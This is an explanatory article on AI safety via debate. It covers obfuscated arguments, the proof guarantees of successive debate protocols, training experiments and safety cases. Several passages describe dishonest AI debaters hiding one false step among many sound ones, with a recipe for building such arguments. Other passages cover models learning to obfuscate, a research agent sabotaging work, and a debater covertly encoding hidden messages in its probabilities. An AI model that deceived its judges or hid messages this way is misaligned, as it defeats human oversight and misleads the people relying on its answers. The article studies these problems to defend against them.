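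The shortcut may not persuade the judge either. An honest debater has to justify it to a judge who lacks the expert's training, or argue the case without it. Two of the honest arguments in the experiments had grown to about 30 claims each with less than half the tree written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it. Even that may not be enough for the whole argument, because if each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being true and the errors are independent, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are true.

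### One flaw in a hundred steps

Suppose a dishonest argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere and that any particular step is probably fine. A judge who checks three steps at random finds the false one 3% of the time.

Now suppose the 100-step argument is true and the opponent is dishonest. The opponent can also say that there must be a mistake somewhere and that any particular step is probably fine. The judge again sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. Every step in the true argument is sound, but so is almost every step in the false one. If the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to have no flaw or one flaw, finding three sound steps raises their confidence in it to only 50.8%. Reaching 90% would take 89 sound steps.

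As with other unchecked claims, the outcome depends on what the judge does by default. If the judge accepts any argument that nobody has refuted, the false argument gets through 97% of the time. But a judge who rejects any argument accused of containing a hidden flaw will reject the true one as well.

The judge has a much easier task if the argument contains several flaws. The table assumes 100 steps and random checks.

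| False steps | Chance that three checks find one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 90 |
| 5 | 14% | 37 |
| 10 | 27% | 20 |
| 20 | 49% | 10 |

An opponent that can narrow the search also helps. If it rules out all but ten steps, three checks find a single flaw 30% of the time. If it rules out all but three, the checks always find the flaw.

Partial knowledge is less useful when the debate follows a single path. Suppose the opponent picks half of the remaining argument to examine in each round, so that seven rounds reduce 128 steps to one. An opponent with a 90% chance of picking the half with the flaw in each round reaches the flaw in 48% of debates. With an 80% chance, the figure is 21%, and with random guessing it is less than 1%.

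### Cheap to write, hard to refute

Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct these arguments. The dishonest debater picks a related sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were correct and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It asserts the sub-claim, argues that the answer follows, and then defends both assertions by the same method.

A version in formal logic shows why this hides the flaw. Let *F* be the false conclusion and *A* a statement that nobody can settle. The debater asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second assertion is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first assertion is false, but the second is true, because logic counts any conditional with a false premise as true. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, and nobody knows which because nobody can settle *A*.

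The debater can split either assertion again by using another unsettled statement. Seven levels of splitting produce 128 assertions, only one of which is false. Writing them all out would take 127 unsettled statements, but the debater needs only seven because it has to split only the assertion under challenge.

This works as long as nobody knows whether the chosen statements are true. In other cases, finding the flaw would require solving a problem that no known method can solve in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large number that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and asserting that each range contains none. Both debaters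 know that at least one of these assertions is false, but identifying it requires narrowing down where a factor lies.

*Debate update* gives the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The dishonest debater only has to pick a number *X* and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. Its opponent can't reliably say which half of the claim is wrong. If it could, it could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this being infeasible.

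The gap in effort can therefore be far larger than Brandolini's factor of ten. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) write in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that an honest debater might need exponentially more computation than its dishonest opponent. A developer could give the honest side ten times as much computation, but exponential growth soon exceeds any budget.

This makes an obfuscated argument different from a Gish gallop. Given enough time, a biologist could refute any one of Gish's claims, and under the one-flaw rule would need to refute only one. In an obfuscated argument each step looks sound, so the honest debater can't tell which one to challenge. Extra speaking time barely helps. Having time for six checks instead of three raises the chance of finding one flaw in 100 steps from 3% to 6%, and the dishonest debater can cancel that gain by splitting every step in two.

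Equal budgets don't solve the problem either. Even if the two debaters are copies of the same model with the same computing power, writing the argument is easier than finding its flaw. A stronger dishonest debater would be even harder to beat. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what happens if the dishonest side knows where the flaw is and the honest side doesn't. Irving replied that their work assumes similar debaters, and that a stronger model could steer its argument in ways its opponent couldn't defend against.

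### Possible ways out

A reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. This would probably work for the factoring example. The honest debater could explain that it is much easier to check a proof that RSA-2048 isn't prime than to find its factors. So if no one finds a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that the proof is sound, even though failing to find a factor proves very little. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate.

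The physics arguments are harder to expose this way. A physicist may distrust an approach because similar ones have turned out messy, but a judge who hasn't solved similar problems can't check this impression. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest argument looks messy. A second debate helps only when the honest debater can explain why the argument is suspicious, and experts often know more than they can explain to a layperson.

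Another suggestion was to make both debaters write out their full arguments in plain language before the debate. Each could then quote any passage in the other's text that seemed unsupported and demand the sentences that support it. The researchers agreed that this works when the arguments are short enough to write down. In the earlier example, a judge model could read all 100 steps instead of sampling three. But debate was supposed to let people trust arguments far too long to write out, and this solution doesn't work for those.

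Another objection was that most bad arguments aren't obfuscated. People on opposite sides of a political or religious question often start from different assumptions, so comparing their arguments step by step won't settle the question. This may well be true of people, but two copies of one model start with the same knowledge and can still face an obfuscated argument, so different assumptions would be an additional problem for debate.

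The most promising reply is to reject any argument that a few small errors could overturn. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example about research papers. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it, and a debater lists two-thirds of the papers as doing so. If the claim is false, the debater must have wrongly listed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those on the list. Checking one listed paper at random therefore exposes an error at least one time in four, and checking nine exposes one more than 90% of the time.

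If the debater instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one miscounted paper is enough to reverse the result, and the opponent may have to check all 50. Li and colleagues let the opponent win by showing that an argument is this fragile. Debaters therefore have to make arguments that only many errors could overturn, so a dishonest debater can no longer hide a single decisive error among many sound steps.

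The same rule rejects the argument even when 50 papers do support the claim. Barnes pointed out in the 2025 discussion that the stability condition in Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol seems to rule out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. Barnes also said that the original post never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring arguments that might be obfuscated, and that the problem had always been that the judge would ignore many true arguments too.

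How serious this problem is depends on whether honest debaters can find sturdier arguments for the same conclusions. They need only one such argument for each question, and several independent lines of evidence would often be enough. Barnes acknowledged that some of the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have failed to look for sturdier arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving treat it as an open question whether independent evidence is available in practice. Judges would also have to recognise when evidence is independent, because ten papers that rely on the same faulty dataset can all be wrong.

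### How often does it happen?

The human experiments remain the main evidence that debaters will use obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the arguments arose naturally in those experiments, and they think debaters in some settings are likely to end up using them. Nobody seems to have published a clear case of a language model winning a debate with one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described avoiding the problem as an area of active research.

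Debate training has so far produced cruder tactics than obfuscated arguments. For example, Kenton and colleagues found messages in which their trained critics emphatically claimed that a solution had an irrefutable flaw. The solution was often correct, so these claims are closer to insincere objections than to obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou trained models on a protocol designed to prevent obfuscation, but their models were too small to show whether capable debaters would attempt it.

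The lack of cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Irving said in 2025 that the experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect it. Researchers also tend to choose questions with short, checkable answers, which leave little room to hide a flaw. And if a model did win this way, the transcript would show a plausible argument that the honest side had failed to rebut, so someone counting wins and losses would record an ordinary defeat.

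Barnes would prefer experiments in which well-trained judges engage closely with each debate, and would require the judges to reach the right answer very reliably. Experiments that look for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline need many debates, so each debate has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed that experiments should meet a high standard, and said his group hoped to run more human debates and build datasets aimed at obfuscated arguments.

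The problem could be uncommon. Barnes finds it plausible that the recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims, because a debater's knowledge may be organised so that it usually reveals which branch is wrong. Most of what debaters know may also be supported by a short argument that holds up under challenge. Both possibilities can be tested, but the researchers had not systematically shown the 2020 arguments to other physicists to see whether they could find the flaws.

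Software is a plausible place for the problem to appear. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without knowing where, and the programmer may not know either. An AI system could write such code without meaning to hide anything. If code like this passed review more often than clear code with visible mistakes, training would reward the model for writing it.

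### When a draw is enough

Obfuscated arguments are a serious obstacle to using debate to show that an AI system is safe. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system can be used safely in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The company would train the agent through debate and then have to show that good debating makes the agent mostly honest.

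Nobody can check all the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a process that would take too much work to run. Debaters would write out every possible argument and counterargument, and judges would examine every branch. If this process reliably leads to the truth and debate produces the same verdicts, debate leads to the truth too. Buhl and colleagues name obfuscated arguments as the main way this reasoning could fail. The full process would expose the flaw in such an argument because a judge would eventually reach it, but a real debate follows only one branch and would probably miss it.

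A dishonest debater can cause trouble just by forcing a draw. In earlier protocols, a debater loses if it can't identify a flaw in its opponent's argument. The honest argument has no flaw, and nobody can find the flaw in the dishonest one, so the debate is a draw. Suppose a win earns a reward of 1 and a draw earns 0.5. A model then earns 0.5 whether it defends the truth against an obfuscated argument or defends a falsehood with one. Training therefore doesn't favor the truth, and even a slight bias in the judge could tip the model towards the false answer.

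The research tasks in the sketch would take a person 5 to 15 days, so a full argument for an answer could be very long. The sketch allows for occasional mistakes, and random errors by the judge should average out over training. But errors from obfuscation would not be random if the model learned to obfuscate whenever the truth was inconvenient.

Buhl and colleagues therefore make the absence of obfuscated arguments one of their key assumptions. They hope to satisfy it with prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The protocol gives no answer when an argument is too fragile, so it could be safe but of little use if many research questions have only fragile arguments. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet turn the sketch into a strong case that a system is safe.

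## Can a protocol guarantee that honesty wins at a reasonable cost?

A debate protocol is the complete set of rules for a debate, including who speaks when, what the judge checks and what each side earns. Since 2018, theorists have tried to design protocols for which they can prove that the honest side wins. Each proof holds only if the judge reads enough of the debate and the honest side does enough computation. If both requirements stay small no matter how long the dishonest side argues or how much it computes, that side gains nothing by outproducing an honest opponent.

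Theorists describe how much computation a protocol needs by how the number of steps grows with the length of the problem. If the growth is polynomial, the number of steps rises as a fixed power of the length, such as its square. If it is exponential, each added symbol multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor. For a problem of length 100, squaring gives 10,000 steps, while doubling a hundred times gives about 10^30, too many for any computer to carry out.

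### What the judge has to read

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate between perfect players. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is playing perfectly in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. But the judge may have to read the whole debate.

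In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how few bits (zeros and ones) a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. They represent a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

Suppose Alice claims that a circuit outputs 0, and Bob claims that it outputs 1. In cross-examination, Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that gate.

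Suppose a circuit has four inputs, all equal to 1. One AND gate combines the first two, an OR gate combines the last two, and a final AND gate combines the results. The true output is 1, so Alice has to write a wrong value somewhere to make it 0. If she writes 0 for the first AND gate, the final gate's value matches its inputs, but the first gate's doesn't. She can move the error to another gate, but at least one gate will always fail to match its inputs. If her claim were true, she could fill in every gate correctly and Bob would have no error to point to.

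For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which gate Bob named, then three more for the value of the gate and its two inputs. The total is

log₂(*s*) + 3.

The judge reads 23 bits for a circuit with 2^20 gates, about a million, and about 33 bits for one with a billion gates. If Alice makes her argument a thousand times longer, she therefore adds only ten bits to the judge's reading. The rules also fix the length of the debate in advance, so neither side can win by refusing to stop.

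Cross-examination can also reduce the judge's work. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate, then Alice writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict. Bob disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method to show that the judge needs to read only on the order of log *n* bits for any problem that an efficient debate can settle, where *n* is the length of the input.

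No protocol can do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, and choosing them at random saves at most about three. For an input of a million bits, the minimum is 20. The paper puts the number the judge actually needs to read at about 20 too, however hard the problem, but this is optimistic. If checking the debate takes a circuit with *n*² gates, the formula gives 43, which is still tiny compared with a million.

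Reading a bit also takes much less work than making a human judgment. Anyone can check an AND gate, but an expert may need a day to check a step such as "this study has no serious flaw." The bit count also leaves out the debaters' work, because the theorem assumes that they have unlimited computing power. For a circuit of manageable size, Bob can run the computation and compare it with what Alice wrote. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, he may need exponential time to learn which statements are false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge can still read so few bits when the debaters have limited computing power.

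### What the honest side has to compute

In the prime-counting debate from the 2018 proposal, the honest side can need far more computation than the judge. Alice has to know the true count, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps for numbers of up to *n* bits. For 100-bit numbers, that is around 10^15 steps, while the judge follows about 100 splits.

The 2018 theorem therefore showed that a winning honest strategy exists, but following it could require searching through every possible solution. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras set out to fix this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024, first released in 2023). "Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater can do their parts with little computation. Their theorem puts no limit on the dishonest debater's computation.

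One simple protocol uses bisection, which repeatedly halves the disputed stretch of a computation. Suppose a program adds 3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 1, 6 and 8. The true total is 36, but Alice claims 38.

1. Alice must give the total halfway through, and she says 17. This is correct, so Bob disputes the second half.
2. Alice says that the total after six numbers is 24. The true figure is 22, so Bob disputes the fifth and sixth additions.
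3. Alice says that the total after five numbers is 21, which is correct. Bob disputes the sixth addition, and the judge sees that 21 plus 1 isn't 24.

Three rounds were enough for eight steps, and 20 would be enough for a million. Bob had to do the eight additions himself, but no more than that. In general, if a program takes *T* steps, the honest side needs about *T* log *T* steps, where the log *T* factor comes from keeping track of its place.

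Extra computing power doesn't help Alice here. She could use it to search for the least conspicuous place to put her error, but Bob would still find the wrong step by running the program and comparing the results. No other protocol protects as strongly against hidden effort.

Bisection requires the judge to read the program's full state at every split. In the example the state is one number, but for a program that reviews a contract it might include the whole contract. Cross-examination avoids this. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one, and the judge reads only the entries relevant to that step. The rules also let a debater question a fresh copy of its opponent, which hasn't seen the debate and so can't adjust its answers to fit it.

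### When the steps need human judgment

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgment as an oracle, a source that a program can consult but can't look inside. The debaters predict what a person would answer, which takes no human time. Only the judge consults real people, and with cross-examination it needs to do so at most once, however long the computation is.

This works directly when people always give the same answer to the same question. To allow for disagreement, Alice instead gives a probability for each answer. Suppose Alice reviews the published studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out, estimating that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

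Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long computation, so the theorem requires that small shifts in them have only a limited effect on the result. If every probability shifts by at most ε, the chance of the final answer must shift by less than *K*ε for some number *K*. An average over a population easily meets this condition, but a computation of whether the number of people answering yes is odd or even does not, because one changed answer reverses the result.

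The number of human judgments then grows with *K*² but not with the length of the computation. In theory, this greatly reduces the number of judgments needed, but the published constants are so large that even with *K* = 1, the judge must collect about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. The constants were presumably chosen to keep the proof simple, and a practical version could accept less certainty. The honest side is also guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning each debate, so the judge would have to repeat the debate and go with the majority.

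A larger limitation is that Alice has to write out an argument that people could check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, points out that an AI may reach an answer by a short route that people can't follow. Suppose its argument has 1,000 steps and each would need another 1,000 to explain. Writing everything out would take Alice a million steps, while writing the original 1,000 and explaining only the one that Bob disputed would take 2,000.

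But this saving depends on Bob knowing which step to dispute, and obfuscated arguments prevent him from knowing. The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem she claims to have solved. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice for the factors. He knows the answer, so he can expose a bluff. However, the copy could admit that it doesn't know, and for some problems Bob can't create a test case with a known answer. One of the researchers wrote in the discussion that they didn't know how to make this protocol work.

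### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the protocol in July 2026, after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The debate now goes as follows.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward if her answer agrees with a random draw from his estimate.
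2. Alice bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together, these imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from his earlier estimate in the direction Alice bet on, she wins the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
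4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat the process with that one.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice's bet pays according to the gap between that verdict and Bob's estimate.

Bob loses whatever Alice wins. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. If Bob had to pick out the false one, he would be wrong nine times out of ten. Here he can instead say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the original claim is false.

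Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low. She wins 0.1 the nine times in ten that the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false. Her average gain is zero, so she no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from Bob.

A dishonest Bob can also use the same estimates to spread a large lie over many small ones when a long argument depends on every subclaim. Suppose all ten subclaims and the conclusion are true, but Bob insists that the conclusion is false. He can again give each subclaim a 90% chance. Alice now wins her bet every time, but she wins only 0.1, and with 100 subclaims she would win 0.01.

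The stability condition prevents this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. When ten subclaims must all hold, ρ is 10. When two-thirds of the studies in a field support a claim that needs a majority, ρ is about 4, however many studies there are. To make that claim look false, Bob has to lower his estimates for the supporting studies by about 25 percentage points on average, which is a large enough change for Alice to bet on.

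The stakes also rise by a factor of ρ in each round, so an honest Alice wins more when she finally exposes Bob than she lost in earlier rounds. Her guaranteed gain over the whole debate is still small. In a debate *d* levels deep, she earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, which is 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and *d* is 5. A training run would have to pick out that signal from a good deal of noise.

An honest Alice with a stable argument wins on average however much computing power Bob has, but an honest Bob needs more computing power than Alice. In the proof, the amount he needs grows with 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The two sides' effort is therefore comparable, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, only if Alice offers a few subclaims at a time.

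The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find Bob's estimates. It starts with uniform guesses and corrects them whenever Alice has a bet that would beat them on average. After a limited number of corrections, no such bet remains, which shows that a suitable Bob exists. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find him.

### Paying for fragile arguments

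In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced the bets with random checks. As in the earlier research paper example, Bob either wins by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile or picks one of her subclaims to examine. They measure fragility by fractional block sensitivity, which is the same as ρ.

To calculate ρ, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. Any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight of all the subclaims that satisfies this rule. Suppose Alice says that 66 out of 99 papers support her claim, and she needs a majority. It takes 17 errors to overturn the result, so each of the 66 papers can have a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she lists only 50 papers, a single error overturns the result, so each paper needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50.

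Bob picks subclaims at random in proportion to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, the weights of her false subclaims must add up to at least 1, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, and Alice can't make his calculation harder by choosing subclaims that nobody can settle.

A single debate exposes a false conclusion only if it makes a lucky pick at every level of the argument, so with *d* levels its chance of success is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and 293 debates would expose the false conclusion with 99% probability. If every claim rested on 99 others, checking the whole argument would take about 970,000 human judgments. At ten levels the chance in one debate falls below one in a million, so even sturdy arguments can require a very large number of debates when they are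 deep.

The new protocol also gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate, because Li and colleagues prove their result for each question separately. Prover-estimator debate protects against a dishonest Alice only on average over many questions, so a model could be wrong on a small share of them and still earn nearly the best reward.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy in their protocol, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, however, Bob's winning estimates depend on how Alice plays, so the theory treats Alice as a leader who commits to a strategy and Bob as a follower who adapts to it (a Stackelberg game). Training two models that keep adapting to each other is harder than training each towards a fixed best strategy.

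These improvements don't remove the need for many human judgments. Li and colleagues prove that any method with only black-box access to human judgment needs on the order of ρ^*d* judgments to check such an argument. In the three-level example, a checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 63 judgments, even if it can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help. The bound assumes that each judgment at the bottom of the argument is about a different question.

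The lower bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge consults people only once, because the bound also counts the judgments that Bob predicts for himself. In doubly-efficient debate, he has already checked every step, so he has done the work that the judge avoids. To beat the bound, a future protocol would have to use something the black-box model leaves out, such as knowledge of how people reach their judgments.

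A judge may not need a second AI when the result can tolerate a few wrong answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two equally capable models, one of them truthful. In their protocols, a single AI convinces a judge that it has correctly carried out a computation that uses human answers, provided that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of those answers were wrong. If that fraction is 1%, the version that needs the fewest human judgments takes on the order of 100, but it protects only against a cheating AI with limited computing power. The judge must also know the whole computation in advance, while Li and colleagues let the debaters build the argument as they go. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-AI protocol of this kind can cover every computation, because when any one answer could reverse the result, the judge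 may have to check them all.

### A correct verdict with a hidden message

A debater can also use length to pursue a goal besides winning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) considers a debater that argues for the correct answer but also wants to tell the judge something else. For example, the debater might show that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

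In the version of doubly-efficient debate that allows for disagreement between people, Alice's probabilities only have to be roughly right, so she can encode a message by pushing all of them slightly up or slightly down. With *K* = 1, a push of up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, barely changes her chance of winning. One such push conveys almost nothing, but the total information grows in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the push. With a push of 1/2,400, it becomes substantial after about six million steps. A push half that size would need four times as many steps.

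The theorem measures information in the transcript. A human judge might never notice the pattern, but an AI judge or someone who analysed many transcripts could. A longer debate therefore gives an honest winner more room to influence its reader, even when the extra length can't change the verdict.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a steady bias across many steps as well as a large error in one. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so averaging over 100 steps can reveal a bias about ten times smaller than a single step can. In their analysis, a debater with a detectable bias then wins less than 1% of the time, while an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The judge has to examine more steps, so the protocol saves less human effort.

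### What happened in training

Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages. They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, in addition to the 1-billion-parameter model described earlier. Larger language models replaced the human judge and labelled the subclaims as true or false. The estimator was trained on these labels using the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the label (1 for true, 0 for false).

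The estimator didn't improve reliably. Its accuracy stayed around 60% in the smallest model, and its probabilities were all close to 50% in a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model. The smallest prover usually lost reward, and measurements showed that training had hardly changed its behaviour. The larger provers earned about zero. Subclaims also drifted from the claims they were supposed to support, so judging the last subclaim was little help in judging the original answer.

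The theory assumes that Bob's estimates are good enough that Alice can't profit from their errors, that Alice responds to the rewards, and that an honest Alice's subclaims determine whether her claim is true. Each of these problems breaks one of those assumptions. Guan and Hou argue that this mismatch between theory and training is structural and not just a matter of scale.

The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion because the prover barely changed, so its behavior doesn't show where the incentives lead. The debates were also shallow, and the researchers didn't measure obfuscation. But the experiment does show that the step the proof leaves to training can fail. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator on clean subclaims first, then letting the two sides adapt to each other slowly.

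### Who may be stronger

The theorems all define the correct answer as what people would conclude if they checked every step. If people consistently make the same mistake, an honest debater has to defend it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such biases as an open problem in their slides on doubly-efficient debate. Checking one short step should limit the effect of padding and fatigue, but it doesn't help with questions people get wrong even after careful thought.

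In the table, *T* is the number of steps in the computation, *q* the number of subclaims per round, *d* the number of levels and ρ the fragility of the argument.

| Protocol | How much stronger the dishonest side may be | What the theorem assumes of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | No stronger: both sides have unlimited computing power | Follows a fixed polynomial-time procedure and can read the whole debate |
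| Debate with few bits read (2026) | No stronger: both sides have unlimited computing power | Follows a fixed rule and reads every chosen bit correctly |
| Doubly-efficient debate, consistent judgments | Unlimited, if the honest side can afford about *T* log *T* steps | Always gives the same answer to the same question, and both sides can predict it |
| Doubly-efficient debate, varying judgments | Unlimited, if the honest side can afford about *K*²*T* log *T* steps | Answers vary, but both sides can estimate how often people give each one |
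| Prover-estimator debate, honest prover | Unlimited, if the prover has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim | Judges the final claim correctly |
| Prover-estimator debate, honest estimator | No stronger: the estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows with 2^(3*q*) | Judges the final claim correctly |
| Block-sensitivity debate (October 2026) | Unlimited, if an honest prover has a sturdy argument and can answer every subclaim | Judges one final claim correctly in each debate, over roughly ρ^*d* debates |

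## What do war-of-attrition models say about who gives up first?

The protocols in the previous section fix the length of a debate in advance, but most arguments between people have no such limit, and a side may win because the other gives up. Game theorists model this as a war of attrition, in which both sides lose something for as long as they continue, and the side that holds out longer wins the prize. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, the biologist John Maynard Smith (1974) used the model to explain contests in which two animals display at each other, without fighting, until one retreats.

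### Two equal sides

Suppose two sides want a prize worth *v*, and each side's payoff falls by 1 per unit of time while the contest lasts. If one is prepared to wait until time 3 and the other until time 5, the contest ends at time 3. Both payoffs have fallen by 3, and the more patient side takes the prize. The extra time it was prepared to wait doesn't reduce its payoff.

No fixed waiting time is stable if everyone uses it. If all contestants waited until the same time *m*, someone prepared to wait slightly longer would always win. A very large *m* doesn't solve this, because contestants who all wait until *m* win half the time and gain *v*/2 − *m* on average, where *v* is the value of the prize. Once *m* is more than *v*/2, they would do better to quit immediately. A stable strategy therefore has to make the quitting time unpredictable.

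To find it, consider a side deciding whether to stay for another short interval *dt*. Staying costs *dt*. If the opponent quits at rate λ, the side has a probability λ*dt* of winning the prize during that interval. It is indifferent between staying and quitting only if

λ*v* = 1, so λ = 1/*v*.

If the opponent quit faster than this, staying would always be worthwhile, and if it quit more slowly, staying would never be. The prize and the cost don't change over time, so the quitting rate doesn't either. The chance that a side is prepared to pay more than *x* is then

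e^(−*x*/*v*),

which is an exponential distribution with mean *v*. For a prize worth 10, a side is prepared to pay more than 10 in 37% of contests and more than 20 in 14%. This is less foolish than it sounds, because the money already spent is gone whether the side quits or not. At each moment, it only compares the next small cost with the chance that the opponent is about to quit.

Neither side gains anything on average. A side will choose its waiting time at random only if every waiting time has the same expected gain, and that gain must be zero because quitting immediately gets zero. If each side quits at rate 1/*v*, the contest lasts *v*/2 on average. Each side therefore loses an average of *v*/2 by waiting, which cancels out its even chance of a prize worth *v*, and their combined losses equal the prize's full value.

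Maynard Smith was looking for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can displace once everyone has adopted it. He showed that a contestant with a fixed waiting time couldn't displace the exponential strategy, but his argument was incomplete. Bishop, Broom and Southwell (2019) recall in *Chris Cannings* that he mentioned the gap to the mathematician Chris Cannings. In 1978, Bishop and Cannings proved that the exponential strategy is the only stable one (Helgesson and Wennberg, 2018, *The N-Player War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players*).

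Threatening to continue doesn't help a contestant in this model. If announcements need not be true, every contestant will announce that it will go on forever. Maynard Smith argued that even a truthful announcement wouldn't help, because the opponent could ignore an announcement of a long time and outlast a contestant that announced a short one.

Evidence from animals only partly supports the model. Maynard Smith cited a study of Siamese fighting fish in which contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until near the end. But *Single Equalizer Strategy with no Information Transfer for Conflict Escalation* (Engel and Feigel, 2018) discusses data on male bowl and doily spiders whose fight lengths did not follow the exponential pattern, even between spiders of the same size. The spiders may have been assessing each other, or the toll of fighting may have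 risen faster as fights went on.

### When one side pays more

Now suppose side *i* pays *c*ᵢ per hour to stay in and values the prize at *v*ᵢ, and both sides know all the costs and values. Side *i* is indifferent between staying and quitting when the quitting rate of its opponent, side *j*, times *v*ᵢ equals *c*ᵢ, so side *j* must quit at rate *c*ᵢ/*v*ᵢ. By the same reasoning, side *i* must quit at rate *c*ⱼ/*v*ⱼ.

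Suppose winning is worth 10 units of effort to both an honest and a dishonest debater. Each hour of debate takes 20 units from the honest debater and 10 from the dishonest one, because refuting claims takes more work than making them.

| | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly cost divided by prize | 2 | 1 |
| Quitting rate per hour | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of winning | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average amount won | 6.67 | 3.33 |
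| Average cost | 6.67 | 3.33 |

Continuing reduces the honest debater's payoff twice as fast as its opponent's, yet the honest debater quits at half its opponent's rate and so wins two times in three. If continuing reduced its payoff four times as fast as its opponent's, it would win four times in five.

This happens because each side's quitting rate depends on how burdensome staying is for the other side, not for itself. Staying is very burdensome for the honest debater, so it will stay only if its opponent is likely to quit soon. In equilibrium, the dishonest debater therefore has to quit quickly.

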